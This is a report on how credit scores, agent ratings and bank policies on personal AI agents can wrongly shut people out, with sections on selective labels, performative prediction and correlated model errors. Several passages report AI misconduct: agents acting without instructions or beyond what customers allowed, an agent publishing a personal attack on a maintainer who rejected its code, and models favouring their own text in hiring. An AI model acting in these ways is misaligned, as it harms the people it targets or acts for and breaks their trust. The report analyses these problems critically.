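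Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* argues that ordinary credit files, too, reflect a history of job discrimination, debt collection and redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often Black ones. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) cites research showing that automated credit systems can penalise people for having student debt even when their payments are up to date, which disproportionately affects Black borrowers.

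Rent records could make this better or worse. The Georgetown article criticises standard scores for leaving out rent and utility payments. Including them could help people who pay their bills but have never had a loan. This is consistent with the Federal Reserve's warning, because much depends on what the records include. If landlords report only payments made on time, the data can help reliable tenants without adding missed payments to anyone's file. The Leadership Conference says that evidence on the benefits of such reporting is mixed, and that reporting missed payments as well carries significant risks. A tenant who withholds rent because the heating is broken could look like one who can't pay. Eviction records are even riskier, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023) describes inaccuracies and racial disparities in those landlords use to screen tenants.

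Supporters of AI lending reply that the existing system already shuts many people out. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said in July 2026 that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide how best to use it (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). Dalberg, a consultancy, also sees promise in lending with machine learning and new kinds of data in *Smarter systems, higher stakes* (2026), though it calls its analysis "directional rather than exhaustive". Some lenders use traces of a person's online behaviour. Accessible Law says these predict repayment as well as traditional data, and that combining the two is more accurate than using either alone, so lenders refuse fewer good customers.

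This is a strong argument for people with no credit history, since a lender that knows nothing about them will probably refuse them. But greater overall accuracy doesn't show who benefits. A model could approve many more people from one group while refusing more good borrowers from another, and still be more accurate on average.

US regulators are under pressure to look for such differences. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework ignores the risk of unfair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). In an earlier submission to members of Congress, Better Markets (2026)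 argued that AI models discriminate largely through data that looks neutral. It wants regulators to keep reviewing lenders for disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another.

Reviewers need to know each applicant's group for such a review, but US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race except for mortgages, so reviewers often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. These are proxies too, and mistakes in the estimates can hide a real difference between groups or exaggerate a small one.

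## How an agent's score reaches the person behind it

Credit and fraud scores describe Ana or her payment, while a rating describes her agent, but Ana still loses access when a service turns the agent away. If a shop refuses her agent, she can buy a washing machine elsewhere. Loosemore also expects people to send agents to challenge parking fines, chase housing repairs, put together benefits applications and apply for special educational support for a child. Refusals in these cases are harder to get around because Ana has only one council to appeal to, and it sets the deadline.

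Suppose Ana has 28 days to appeal a $120 parking fine, and her agent submits the appeal on day 27. The council's website rejects the agent because of its low rating, and Ana reads the agent's message about the rejection on day 29, after the deadline. She now owes $120, however good her case was.

A service that connects the agent's conduct with Ana's account may also blame her. It may freeze the account, treat her later requests as suspicious or make her pay for the agent's mistakes. How likely this is depends on whether the service can tell Ana and her agent apart.

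### Agents that sign and agents that use the customer's login

A service can recognise an agent that signs its requests, but an agent working in Ana's browser may look just like Ana. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button.

The two kinds of agent probably expose Ana to different risks:

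| | Agent that signs its requests | Agent in Ana's browser session |
|---|---|---|
| What the service sees | Software from a named operator | Ana's login, cookies and device |
| Whose record suffers after odd behaviour | The agent's, and so that of everyone who uses it | Ana's |
| What a block does | Stops the agent, while Ana can still log in | May lock Ana out too |

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major American banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. One executive said the bank had trouble telling agents apart, and telling an agent the customer had authorised from one that had broken in. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and Morgan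 Stanley said it hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms.

If a bank tries to block agents it can't identify, it will also block people. If agents made 1% of a million logins, and a detector caught 80% of the agents and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the humans, the bank would block 8,000 agents and 4,950 people. Nearly four in ten blocked logins would be human. People who navigate by keyboard or use a screen reader might be wrongly blocked more often than others, for the same reasons that other behavioural checks are risky.

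A strict ban also gives customers who want an agent to pay their bills a reason to choose one that imitates them, because the bank can easily turn away an agent that identifies itself but may let an imitator through. The bank then learns less about the software in its accounts than if it had let some agents in openly.

### Royal Bank of Canada shuts the agents out

On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, told customers that it would block third-party personal AI agents from online banking because of concerns about fraud and consumer harm, as PYMNTS reported in *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block covers every part of RBC's digital services that requires a login.

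In an internal memo, the heads of RBC's technology and personal banking divisions wrote that a full security review had found an unacceptable risk to customers, according to *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They mentioned exposure to legal liability and agents doing things that customers didn't expect. The memo applied to Meta's Muse assistant, which Amazon had blocked a month earlier.

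RBC acknowledged that the decision might disappoint a small portion of its clients. Its chief executive, Dave McKay, wrote that the bank saw the benefit of time-saving AI but that nothing mattered more than the security of client information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). BMO, another large Canadian bank, said it didn't permit agents either. *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) reports that CIBC and TD also block them, so a Canadian who wants to bank through an agent can't easily do so by switching banks.

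RBC judged a whole category of software rather than scoring individual agents, so it treats an agent with a spotless record the same as a malicious one. Ratings could in principle let a bank admit careful agents and raise their spending limits as their scores rise. But ratings would address only part of RBC's objection, because even an agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 will eventually do something its user didn't expect, and somebody will have to pay for it.

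Customers who ignore such a ban may also lose protection. Under terms in RBC's *Always Practice Safe Banking*, the bank won't reimburse losses if the customer broke the agreement or used a device they should have known had software that could reveal their passwords. The clause doesn't name AI agents, but the software it describes might well include a program that stores a banking password so that it can log in by itself.

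#### Safety and cheap deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost no interest. If Ana has $10,000 in an account paying 0.1% and her agent moves it to one paying 4%, she earns $390 more a year, and her bank loses a very cheap source of money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US lenders have raised this possibility with regulators.

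The safety reasons could still be valid. Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions, but lets customers share read-only information with some providers. With read-only access, an agent could tell Ana that her savings earn too little, but she would have to move them herself. Requiring her to do this removes most of the danger of a runaway payment, but that small effort stops many people from ever switching.

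Banks are also building their own agents. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, notes that Citi's new rules for AI agents don't apply to Citi's own. The exemption is defensible, because a bank can test and monitor its own software more easily than a stranger's. But it also means that the agents a customer can use most freely may be the least likely to look for a better bank.

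### Wells Fargo makes the customer answer for the agent

Wells Fargo chose a different approach in its new terms for online services, which took effect on November 24, 2026. Its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Wells Fargo also reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools, so customers carry the risk without a guarantee of access.

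*Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage from the full terms under which an agent's instructions count as authorised by the customer "without further verification". Faisal puts the number of digital banking customers at roughly 70 million. According to Colliander, the bank accepts no duty to check an agent's authority and doesn't monitor the transactions agents make. The customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds what the customer allowed.

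The condition that attracted the most attention requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. Wells Fargo's reason is that customers can give and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see what has happened. That is a real difficulty, but few people keep a record of switching off an app. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised the harder case of a customer who can prove she ordered the agent to stop, but whose agent carries on anyway.

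People were held responsible for what others did on their behalf long before AI agents. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, makes a customer who lets a relative or an employee use an account responsible for that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". But a human helper gets a separate username and password, and the bank offers tools that can limit the helper to viewing balances. An agent that uses the customer's login has no such limits, and the bank's records may not show whether the customer or the agent made a payment.

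#### What the law may still protect

These terms apply only as far as the law allows. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. If a card is lost or stolen, the limit is usually $50 if the customer reports it within two business days. The protection doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer has given access to, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

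Suppose Ana gives an agent her login so that it can pay $600 for a washing machine. On Monday she cancels its permission in the agent's app. On Tuesday the agent pays another $600 by mistake, and on Wednesday she tells the bank. If the law treats the agent as a person she gave access to, she loses the second $600, because the bank didn't know on Tuesday that the permission had ended. If the law treats the payment as unauthorised, she might lose no more than $50. Colliander reports that neither courts nor regulators have decided whether an AI agent counts as a person given access.

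Other banks have similar terms. JPMorgan Chase's terms, updated on October 27, forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and customers who let an AI do so anyway are responsible for all the losses. At Citi, customers are responsible for the damage even if someone hacks the AI tool or the tool leaks their login.

Customers have less reason to choose an agent carefully if they know the bank will refund any mistake. But a bank can absorb a rare, large loss much more easily than a customer can. If one customer in 1,000 lost $5,000 to an agent each year, the average cost would be $5 per customer. Most people would happily pay that for a useful agent, while the unlucky customer might lose everything she had saved. A reliable rating would help most by letting banks tell careful agents from reckless ones, which would make pooling the losses cheap.

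A user could also lose their account if their agent misbehaves. Wells Fargo's May terms allow the bank to suspend online access for any violation of the agreement, and the bank doesn't have to restore it. Mills describes banks blocking agents and preparing to restore customers' access quickly after an incident, but does not report that any bank closed an account because its owner had used an agent. The number of people at risk is also still small. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said that most consumers don't know what agents are.

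### Agents that choose between people

Agents also judge people, for example when an employer's agent sorts job applications or a buyer's agent picks a supplier. The agent may not issue a score, but an applicant it leaves off the shortlist is in the same position as one who scores below a threshold.

Language models, the technology behind most AI agents, may favour text that a language model wrote. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave models two descriptions of the same item, such as a consumer product or a scientific paper, and asked them to choose. A human had written one description, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the other. The models mostly preferred the machine-written version. The researchers warn that agents making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general, which would hurt people who write their own advertisements, applications or proposals.

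Laurito and colleagues asked people to make the same choices as the models, to check whether the machine-written text was better. The human judges liked it less than the models did. If, for example, a model picks the machine's version 80 times in 100 and people pick it 60 times, quality as people see it could explain the 60, but not the other 20.

This is a reasonable test, though people's taste is an imperfect measure of quality, since a judge might find a description dull when it contains exactly the facts a buyer needs. But when an agent shops for someone, that person's taste is what matters. If Ana would have chosen the plainer advertisement, an agent that picks the polished one has served her badly, even if an editor would agree with the agent. The other weakness is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models may write and choose differently.

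#### A taste for machines or for oneself

An early version of the study had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". A preference for one's own writing is a narrower claim than a preference for machine writing, and separating them takes at least two models that both write and choose. Here is an invented example, showing how often each model picks a machine's text over a human's:

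| | Text by model A | Text by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A chooses | 80% | 70% |
| Model B chooses | 80% | 70% |

Model A picks its own text more often than B's, which looks like favouritism until one sees that B does the same. Both models prefer machine-written text to human text, and both like A's writing best. To measure favouritism, compare how much each model prefers its own text to its rival's, and take the average:

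own-model premium = ½ × [(A choosing A − A choosing B) + (B choosing B − B choosing A)]

In the example, the premium is ½ × [10 − 10], or zero. If B had picked its own text 90% of the time, the premium would be ½ × [10 + 10], or 10 percentage points.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the original results by comparing which model wrote each text with which model chose it. It found no detectable tendency for models to prefer their own text, though a small one could have been missed. The result suggests that the models shared a taste for model-written text, which is in one respect worse for people who write without a model. Favouritism between particular models would partly cancel out if employers used many different ones, but a shared taste would count against the same people everywhere.

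Hiring research also points to favouritism. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models compare résumés written by humans with versions written by models, and tried to control for the quality of the content. The models still preferred their own versions to those by humans and by other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. If 10 in 100 of those who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would be.

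The two results may both be right, since they concern different models and different kinds of text. The hiring figures come from a simulation, and a real employer would also look at interviews, references and work samples. Xu and colleagues more than halved the bias with simple measures that made the models less able to recognise or act on their own style, but applicants can't apply those measures. Their only defence is to let a model rewrite the résumé, and if models favour their own writing, it would have to be the model the employer uses.

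### An agent's accusation as evidence

Agents can also publish claims about people where other agents will find them. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh wrote that he worried an employer's AI might find the post while checking a job application and report that he was a bigot.

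Software that searches the web for a person's name may treat a blog post about them as a reference, although it is a poor one. Despite their faults, the rating registries link each rating to the address that gave it, keep replies beside it and mark it if its author withdraws it. A blog post has none of these features by default. A summary of the post may also leave out that its author was a program whose work the person had just rejected.

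Shambaugh also wondered whether an AI would sympathise with a fellow AI. The experiments on machine-written text lend this some support, but liking a product description is very different from believing an accusation, which the experiments didn't test. The single attack on a maintainer shows that an agent can produce a personal attack, at almost no cost, on someone who never agreed to deal with it. It doesn't show that employers' software has ever acted on such a post.

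### People without a well-rated agent

Loosemore compares agents today with smartphones around 2008. He thinks the direction is clear but the volume is uncertain. If he is right, some services may come to treat a well-rated agent as the normal way to get access. No one can measure yet who would lose from that, so the rest of this section is inferred from how present systems work.

People who can't afford a good agent would be at a disadvantage, and so would those who build their own. A large company's agent quickly accumulates a long record, while one run at home for one household may always look new. People who value privacy would face a similar problem if services accepted only agents traceable to a verified person or business.

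Others would lose a good, popular agent through no fault of their own, because some of its users abused it and its rating fell. They could switch to another agent, but they would have to set up their permissions again and might find that their bank doesn't accept the replacement. Losing the agent would be hardest for the people who depend on it most. An agent that fills in forms could be a great help to someone who reads poorly, can't see the screen or doesn't speak the local language, and that person is also the least likely to be able to finish the form alone if the website rejects the agent.

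People who use no agent might be safe at first, because services would keep their websites and phone lines, but they could lose these as other people switch to agents. If a phone line costs $100,000 a year and has 5,000 callers, it costs $20 per caller. If 4,500 of them switch to agents, it costs $200 per caller, and the company has a strong reason to close the line. Many of the remaining 500 would probably be elderly, poor or disabled, or people whose agents had already been refused.

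## How wrong scores reinforce themselves

A scorer normally finds its mistakes by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. This works poorly when the score decides who gets access, because the score then affects both the outcomes and which of them anyone records. A mistake can therefore persist for years, even if nobody cheats.

### No admission, no evidence

Take a service that admits only agents scoring at least 0.9 under the Beta formula. An agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones gets in if:

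(r + 1) / (r + s + 2) ≥ 0.9, which works out as r ≥ 8 + 9s

To reach a score of 0.9, a newcomer with a clean record needs 8 good outcomes, while an agent with one early bad mark needs 17, whether or not it deserved the mark. If the service admits nobody below 0.9, neither agent can earn any good outcomes there, so both would have to find a less demanding service that reports to the same scorer. Letting old ratings fade doesn't solve this, because as the bad mark loses weight, the agent's score only rises from 0.33 to a newcomer's 0.5, which is still too low.

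Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision-maker learns the outcome (the "label") only for the cases it accepts. A lender discovers that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Similarly, if a processor blocks Ana's card payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

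The gap in the data can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of the 2012 applications with known results, LendingClub rejected 337,277 and issued loans for 53,367, of which 8,644 ended in default. Its repayment records would be the same whether half of the rejected applicants would have repaid or none would have.

Scores put many people in the wrong group. *Credit Scores* (2024) compared US borrowers' scores with how often they later defaulted. Subprime borrowers, those with low scores, made up 21% of the population, and 22% of them behaved like borrowers in the better "near prime" group. Another 15% behaved like those in the group below. Researchers can spot these errors because the borrowers had loans to repay or default on.

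Retraining a model on the outcomes of its own decisions can make its errors worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has a certain trait, and the model has a single adjustable number that sets how much having the trait helps an applicant and how much lacking it hurts. If the lender starts with even a slight preference for the trait, it accepts only applicants who have it. They all repay, and the model is retrained only on them, so the number jumps to its maximum. With data on everyone, the number would fall to zero and the lender would accept everyone. No real lender uses a model this simple, but the example shows that more data from accepted applicants doesn't necessarily help.

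Ordinary testing can miss the problem too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

#### Finding out about the people turned away

Lenders have long used the behaviour of accepted applicants to guess how rejected ones would have behaved, a method called reject inference. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind it in 2004 and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

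Another method uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a lenient judge grants bail to defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, the defendants' later behaviour provides evidence of the strict judge's mistakes. This can't work if every decision-maker follows the same score.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model to do as well as possible if the true probability is at the less favourable end. Outcomes from earlier acceptances narrow the ranges. In simulated lending, the method's results came close to those of a lender that knew every outcome.

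A lender can also test its scoring model by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves a random 1% of applicants below its threshold, earns $30 on each loan that is repaid and loses $400 on each default. If 30% default, the average trial loan loses $99, so the experiment costs about $1 for each applicant below the threshold. That is cheap for what the lender could learn about its model, but it does little for any one applicant, who would need to apply 100 times on average to be picked once.

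Small starting limits help more people at once. If every newcomer can make a few $10 payments, as some proposed spending rules for agents allow, each can begin to build a record. Sharing out work in proportion to scores has a similar effect, because agents with low scores still get some. When Chard and colleagues tried this in simulations of their rating service, Cairn, the system identified liars (with a detection score of 0.94 out of 1) almost as well as when agents were chosen at random. A strict minimum score had nearly stopped it from identifying them. Honest agents with a bad rating should also benefit from continuing to get some work, but the simulation didn't measure that.

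Trial loans can also hurt the people who get them. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model in which repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. If repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 50, a loan will, on average, lower the score of a borrower whose chance of repaying is below five in six.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

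A score can also become accurate by changing the person it describes. If a lender thinks Ana is risky, it may charge her more, and the higher payments may push her into default. Economists have worried for almost a century about predictions that affect their own outcomes. Such predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic app reported it empty.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the mathematics of this, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020. In ordinary machine learning, a model learns from a population that stays the same whatever the model predicts. Performative prediction lets the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the population that results from using it, and Risk(θ, D) is its average error on a population D. There are then two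 ways to define a good model:

stable: θ* has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ*)) of any θ

optimal: θ* has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ

A stable model has the lowest error on the population it has produced, so its owner sees no reason to change it. An optimal model has the lowest error when each possible model is measured on the population it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contain evidence against it.

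Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default even if the lender predicted no risk and charged its lowest price. The lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and the extra cost causes some:

actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

If the lender wrongly predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, 14% do. It retrains and predicts 14%, and 11.6% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%. They would also have settled there if the lender had first predicted 6%. The original mistake has disappeared, but the price causes four of every ten defaults.

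Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles like this if the population doesn't react too strongly. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how much the population shifts when the model changes, β how sensitive the model's training is to a shift in the data, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Retraining therefore settles if this ratio is below 1. In the lending example, with squared error, it is 0.4.

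A threshold can violate this condition, because a tiny change in a prediction then causes a large change in treatment. Suppose the lender offers a cheap loan to anyone with a predicted default rate below 8% and an expensive loan to everyone else. If 6% of the borrowers default on the cheap loan and 10% on the expensive one, predictions of 6% and 10% both come true, so both are stable, although only the 6% prediction is optimal. A lender that starts out wrongly believing these borrowers are risky will see that belief confirmed every year.

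Accuracy is a poor defence of a score that affects the outcome it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that such outcomes can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

#### Does refusal make default likelier?

These results come from models, and the evidence from real borrowers is mixed. Some employers check credit records, so a bad record could leave someone without a job and make repayment harder. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) found that in Sweden, one more year with a negative record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000, while the decrease in credit was only a quarter as large. The lost wages probably led some people to miss further payments, which would worsen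 their credit records.

American data don't show the same damage. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) found that removing bankruptcies from credit reports had only small effects on employment and earnings. The results may differ because the studies followed different people. An earlier version of the Swedish study (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) describes its subjects as people at the margins of the formal credit and labour markets, who may have had fewer other ways to find work.

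Refusing credit can also prevent a default. *Credit Supply Shocks, Consumer Borrowing and Bank Competitive Response* (Correia, 2017) studied people who got credit cards because a store linked to a bank opened nearby. The new cards sharply increased borrowing and the risk of default, particularly among risky borrowers. High prices and lost jobs may make default more likely, but a refusal alone may make it less likely.

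### One mistake, many refusals

Someone who is wrongly refused by one service can usually try another. Suppose Ana is honest and applies to three services that each wrongly refuse 5% of honest people. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three refuse her is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If they share one score and one threshold, it is 5%. Among a million honest people, 50,000 would be refused by all three services instead of 125, although each service's error rate is the same in both cases.

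Ana and a fourth lender that sees her three refusals may also take them as strong evidence against her. If all three came from the same score, the second and third add no information.

#### Lenders that had to copy

Peruvian law once required banks to copy one another's ratings of borrowers. Each bank rated its borrowers from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss). If a bank holding at least 20% of a person's debt gave a worse rating than the others, the others had to adopt it. Many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and dollars. If a badly overdue dollar loan made up 19% of someone's debt, a rise in the dollar alone could push that share past 20%. A bank whose loan to them in soles was in good standing then had to downgrade them.

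*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) compared people just above and just below the 20% line between 2001 and 2011. The downgrades reflected no new information about the borrowers, and their effect on ratings was statistically detectable for at most five months. But the downgraded borrowers received less credit for three years. They were more likely than others to pay down their worst loans and to end up with no consumer loans.

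The best field evidence that a copied rating can do lasting harm comes from Peru. Banks there had all the information they needed to see that a downgrade was bad luck. They may still have had a financial reason to act on the downgrade, because the country's rules required them to set aside more money for loans with worse ratings.

#### Separate systems with the same blind spots

Systems can also make the same mistakes without copying. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial AI systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On each of 11 datasets, they counted how often three competing systems all failed on the same item. The table shows the results for three of these datasets and what the error rates would imply if the mistakes were independent:

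| Task (dataset) | Error rates | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Recognising spoken words (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Reading facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |

Some items may be harder than others, which would produce overlapping mistakes in any set of systems. However, Toups and colleagues say they had no difficulty labelling the facial expressions that all three systems got wrong. When the researchers compared dermatologists with AI models on skin images, the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did.

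Improving a system doesn't necessarily help the people whom every system fails. When one of the three commercial systems improved, only 10% of its gains were on items the other two both got wrong. One Amazon update corrected 303 mistakes on a dataset, all on items that at least one competitor had already got right.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this overlap as a ratio:

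homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

A ratio of 1 means the systems overlap no more than chance would predict. The ratio is 400 for the three services that share a score and about 43 for SHOP. Bommasani and colleagues trained models on German credit records and US census data, and found that models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different examples from the same source. The two sets of models had nearly identical average accuracy, so testing each model alone would have missed the difference. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

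Building systems on the same large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch overlapped more than those built on a shared model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Buying from different suppliers, or avoiding a common one, therefore does not guarantee independent judgement.

#### Language models agree when they are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

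Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, which the simulation didn't account for.

To find out where this agreement comes from, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about skills and experience, which is good for employers. But the models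 also became less favourable to older people, and at least nine models rejected 20.1% of applicants over 45, compared with 14.5% of those under 35. Both hiring studies are experiments, so they don't show how many real applicants are rejected everywhere they apply.

#### Whether refusal everywhere is a special wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that shutting someone out everywhere causes a harm that one company's mistake does not. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) had raised a similar worry about applicants being locked out of a whole market. In later work, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She suggests adding some randomness to each firm's choices.

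Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too. Suppose three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms. If the firms share a ranking, any given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, or one in three. If each firm has its own, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also one in three. Kim and colleagues even found that when every firm in a market used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get those they preferred, because several firms wanted them and they could choose.

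This is a good argument about jobs, but it applies less well to most scores that control online access, because a website doesn't run out of places and a bank can usually open another account. These services admit anyone above a threshold, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms would let more people in if the threshold were fixed. They consider a fixed threshold unrealistic in hiring, because it implies that variety creates extra jobs, but it is a reasonable assumption for websites and bank accounts.

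Variety would also let more fraudsters in. If each of three services independently catches 90% of them, a fraudster has a 27% chance of getting past at least one, compared with 10% if all three share a score. Whether variety is worth that risk depends on how much harm a single wrong admission can do. An extra program reading a public web page does little damage, but a thief with a bank account can do a lot.

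#### When agents repeat a complaint

When AI agents rate one another, one mistaken rating could lead to many. Suppose an agent's only rating is a bad one it didn't deserve, and five other agents read that rating and repeat it as their own without using the agent. Its Beta score falls from 0.33 to 0.125, and the number of good outcomes it needs to reach 0.9 rises from 17 to 62. The confidence value that Cairn reports would rise from 0.25 to 0.67, because the formula counts the copies as new evidence.

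If the five raters reported that they had only inspected the agent, Cairn would count their ratings at half weight, and the agent would need 40 good outcomes. A more complete solution would be to record which ratings come from a rater's own experience and count the rest once.

Chard and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a system could fail quite suddenly. Some agents, the slanderers, gave every other agent the worst possible rating. While the slanderers were a minority, the system almost never flagged honest agents as bad, but as the slanderers approached half of all raters, it flagged nearly every honest agent. The slanderers were designed to lie, and the honest raters always reported what they had seen, so the simulations didn't test what happens when raters copy each other. But a false complaint that most raters repeat would presumably have much the same effect.

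Raters can also share a mistake without reading one another's ratings. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it made the same mistakes. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong. A highly capable new agent could therefore get poor ratings from many honest but weaker ones.

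### How long a bad mark should last

Even a rating that was fair at first can mislead once a person's circumstances change. Garmaise and Natividad also studied people in Peru whose lenders had all given them the lowest rating. These people borrowed much less afterwards, and the rating itself accounted for 25% to 65% of the drop at various points over the next three years. The rest presumably came from whatever had caused the default, such as illness or a lost job.

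Most countries let credit records expire, and people clearly benefit when negative marks disappear. In *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017) followed 246,000 Americans whose bankruptcies or unpaid debts dropped off their reports after seven years. Their credit scores, number of credit cards, credit limits and debts all rose. *Bad credit, no problem?* compared people whose type of bankruptcy leaves the record after seven years with those whose type stays for ten, and also found large increases in credit after removal.

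These studies compare the people who benefit with people who don't, so they can't show whether the gains harm anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people with clean records default at a rate of 4% and 250 people with old marks default at 9%. If the marks are deleted, the lender can't tell the two groups apart and sees only a combined default rate of 5%, which makes the 250 look much safer than before and the 1,000 slightly riskier.

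Chile tried this on a national scale. In February 2012 a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for people who owed less than about $5,000 in total. This cleared the records of 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults. Banks could still see missed payments on bank loans but no longer saw those on department-store cards or bounced cheques. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, estimated how the change affected each borrower's apparent risk, and then what happened to borrowing:

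| | Borrowers who now looked safer | Borrowers who now looked riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the cost lenders would expect | −29% | +22% |
| Change in borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |

Because the deletion made more people look riskier than safer, total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The people who lost most were poorer and less likely to own a home. They had clean records but otherwise resembled people who had defaulted, and the deletion removed the best evidence in their favour.

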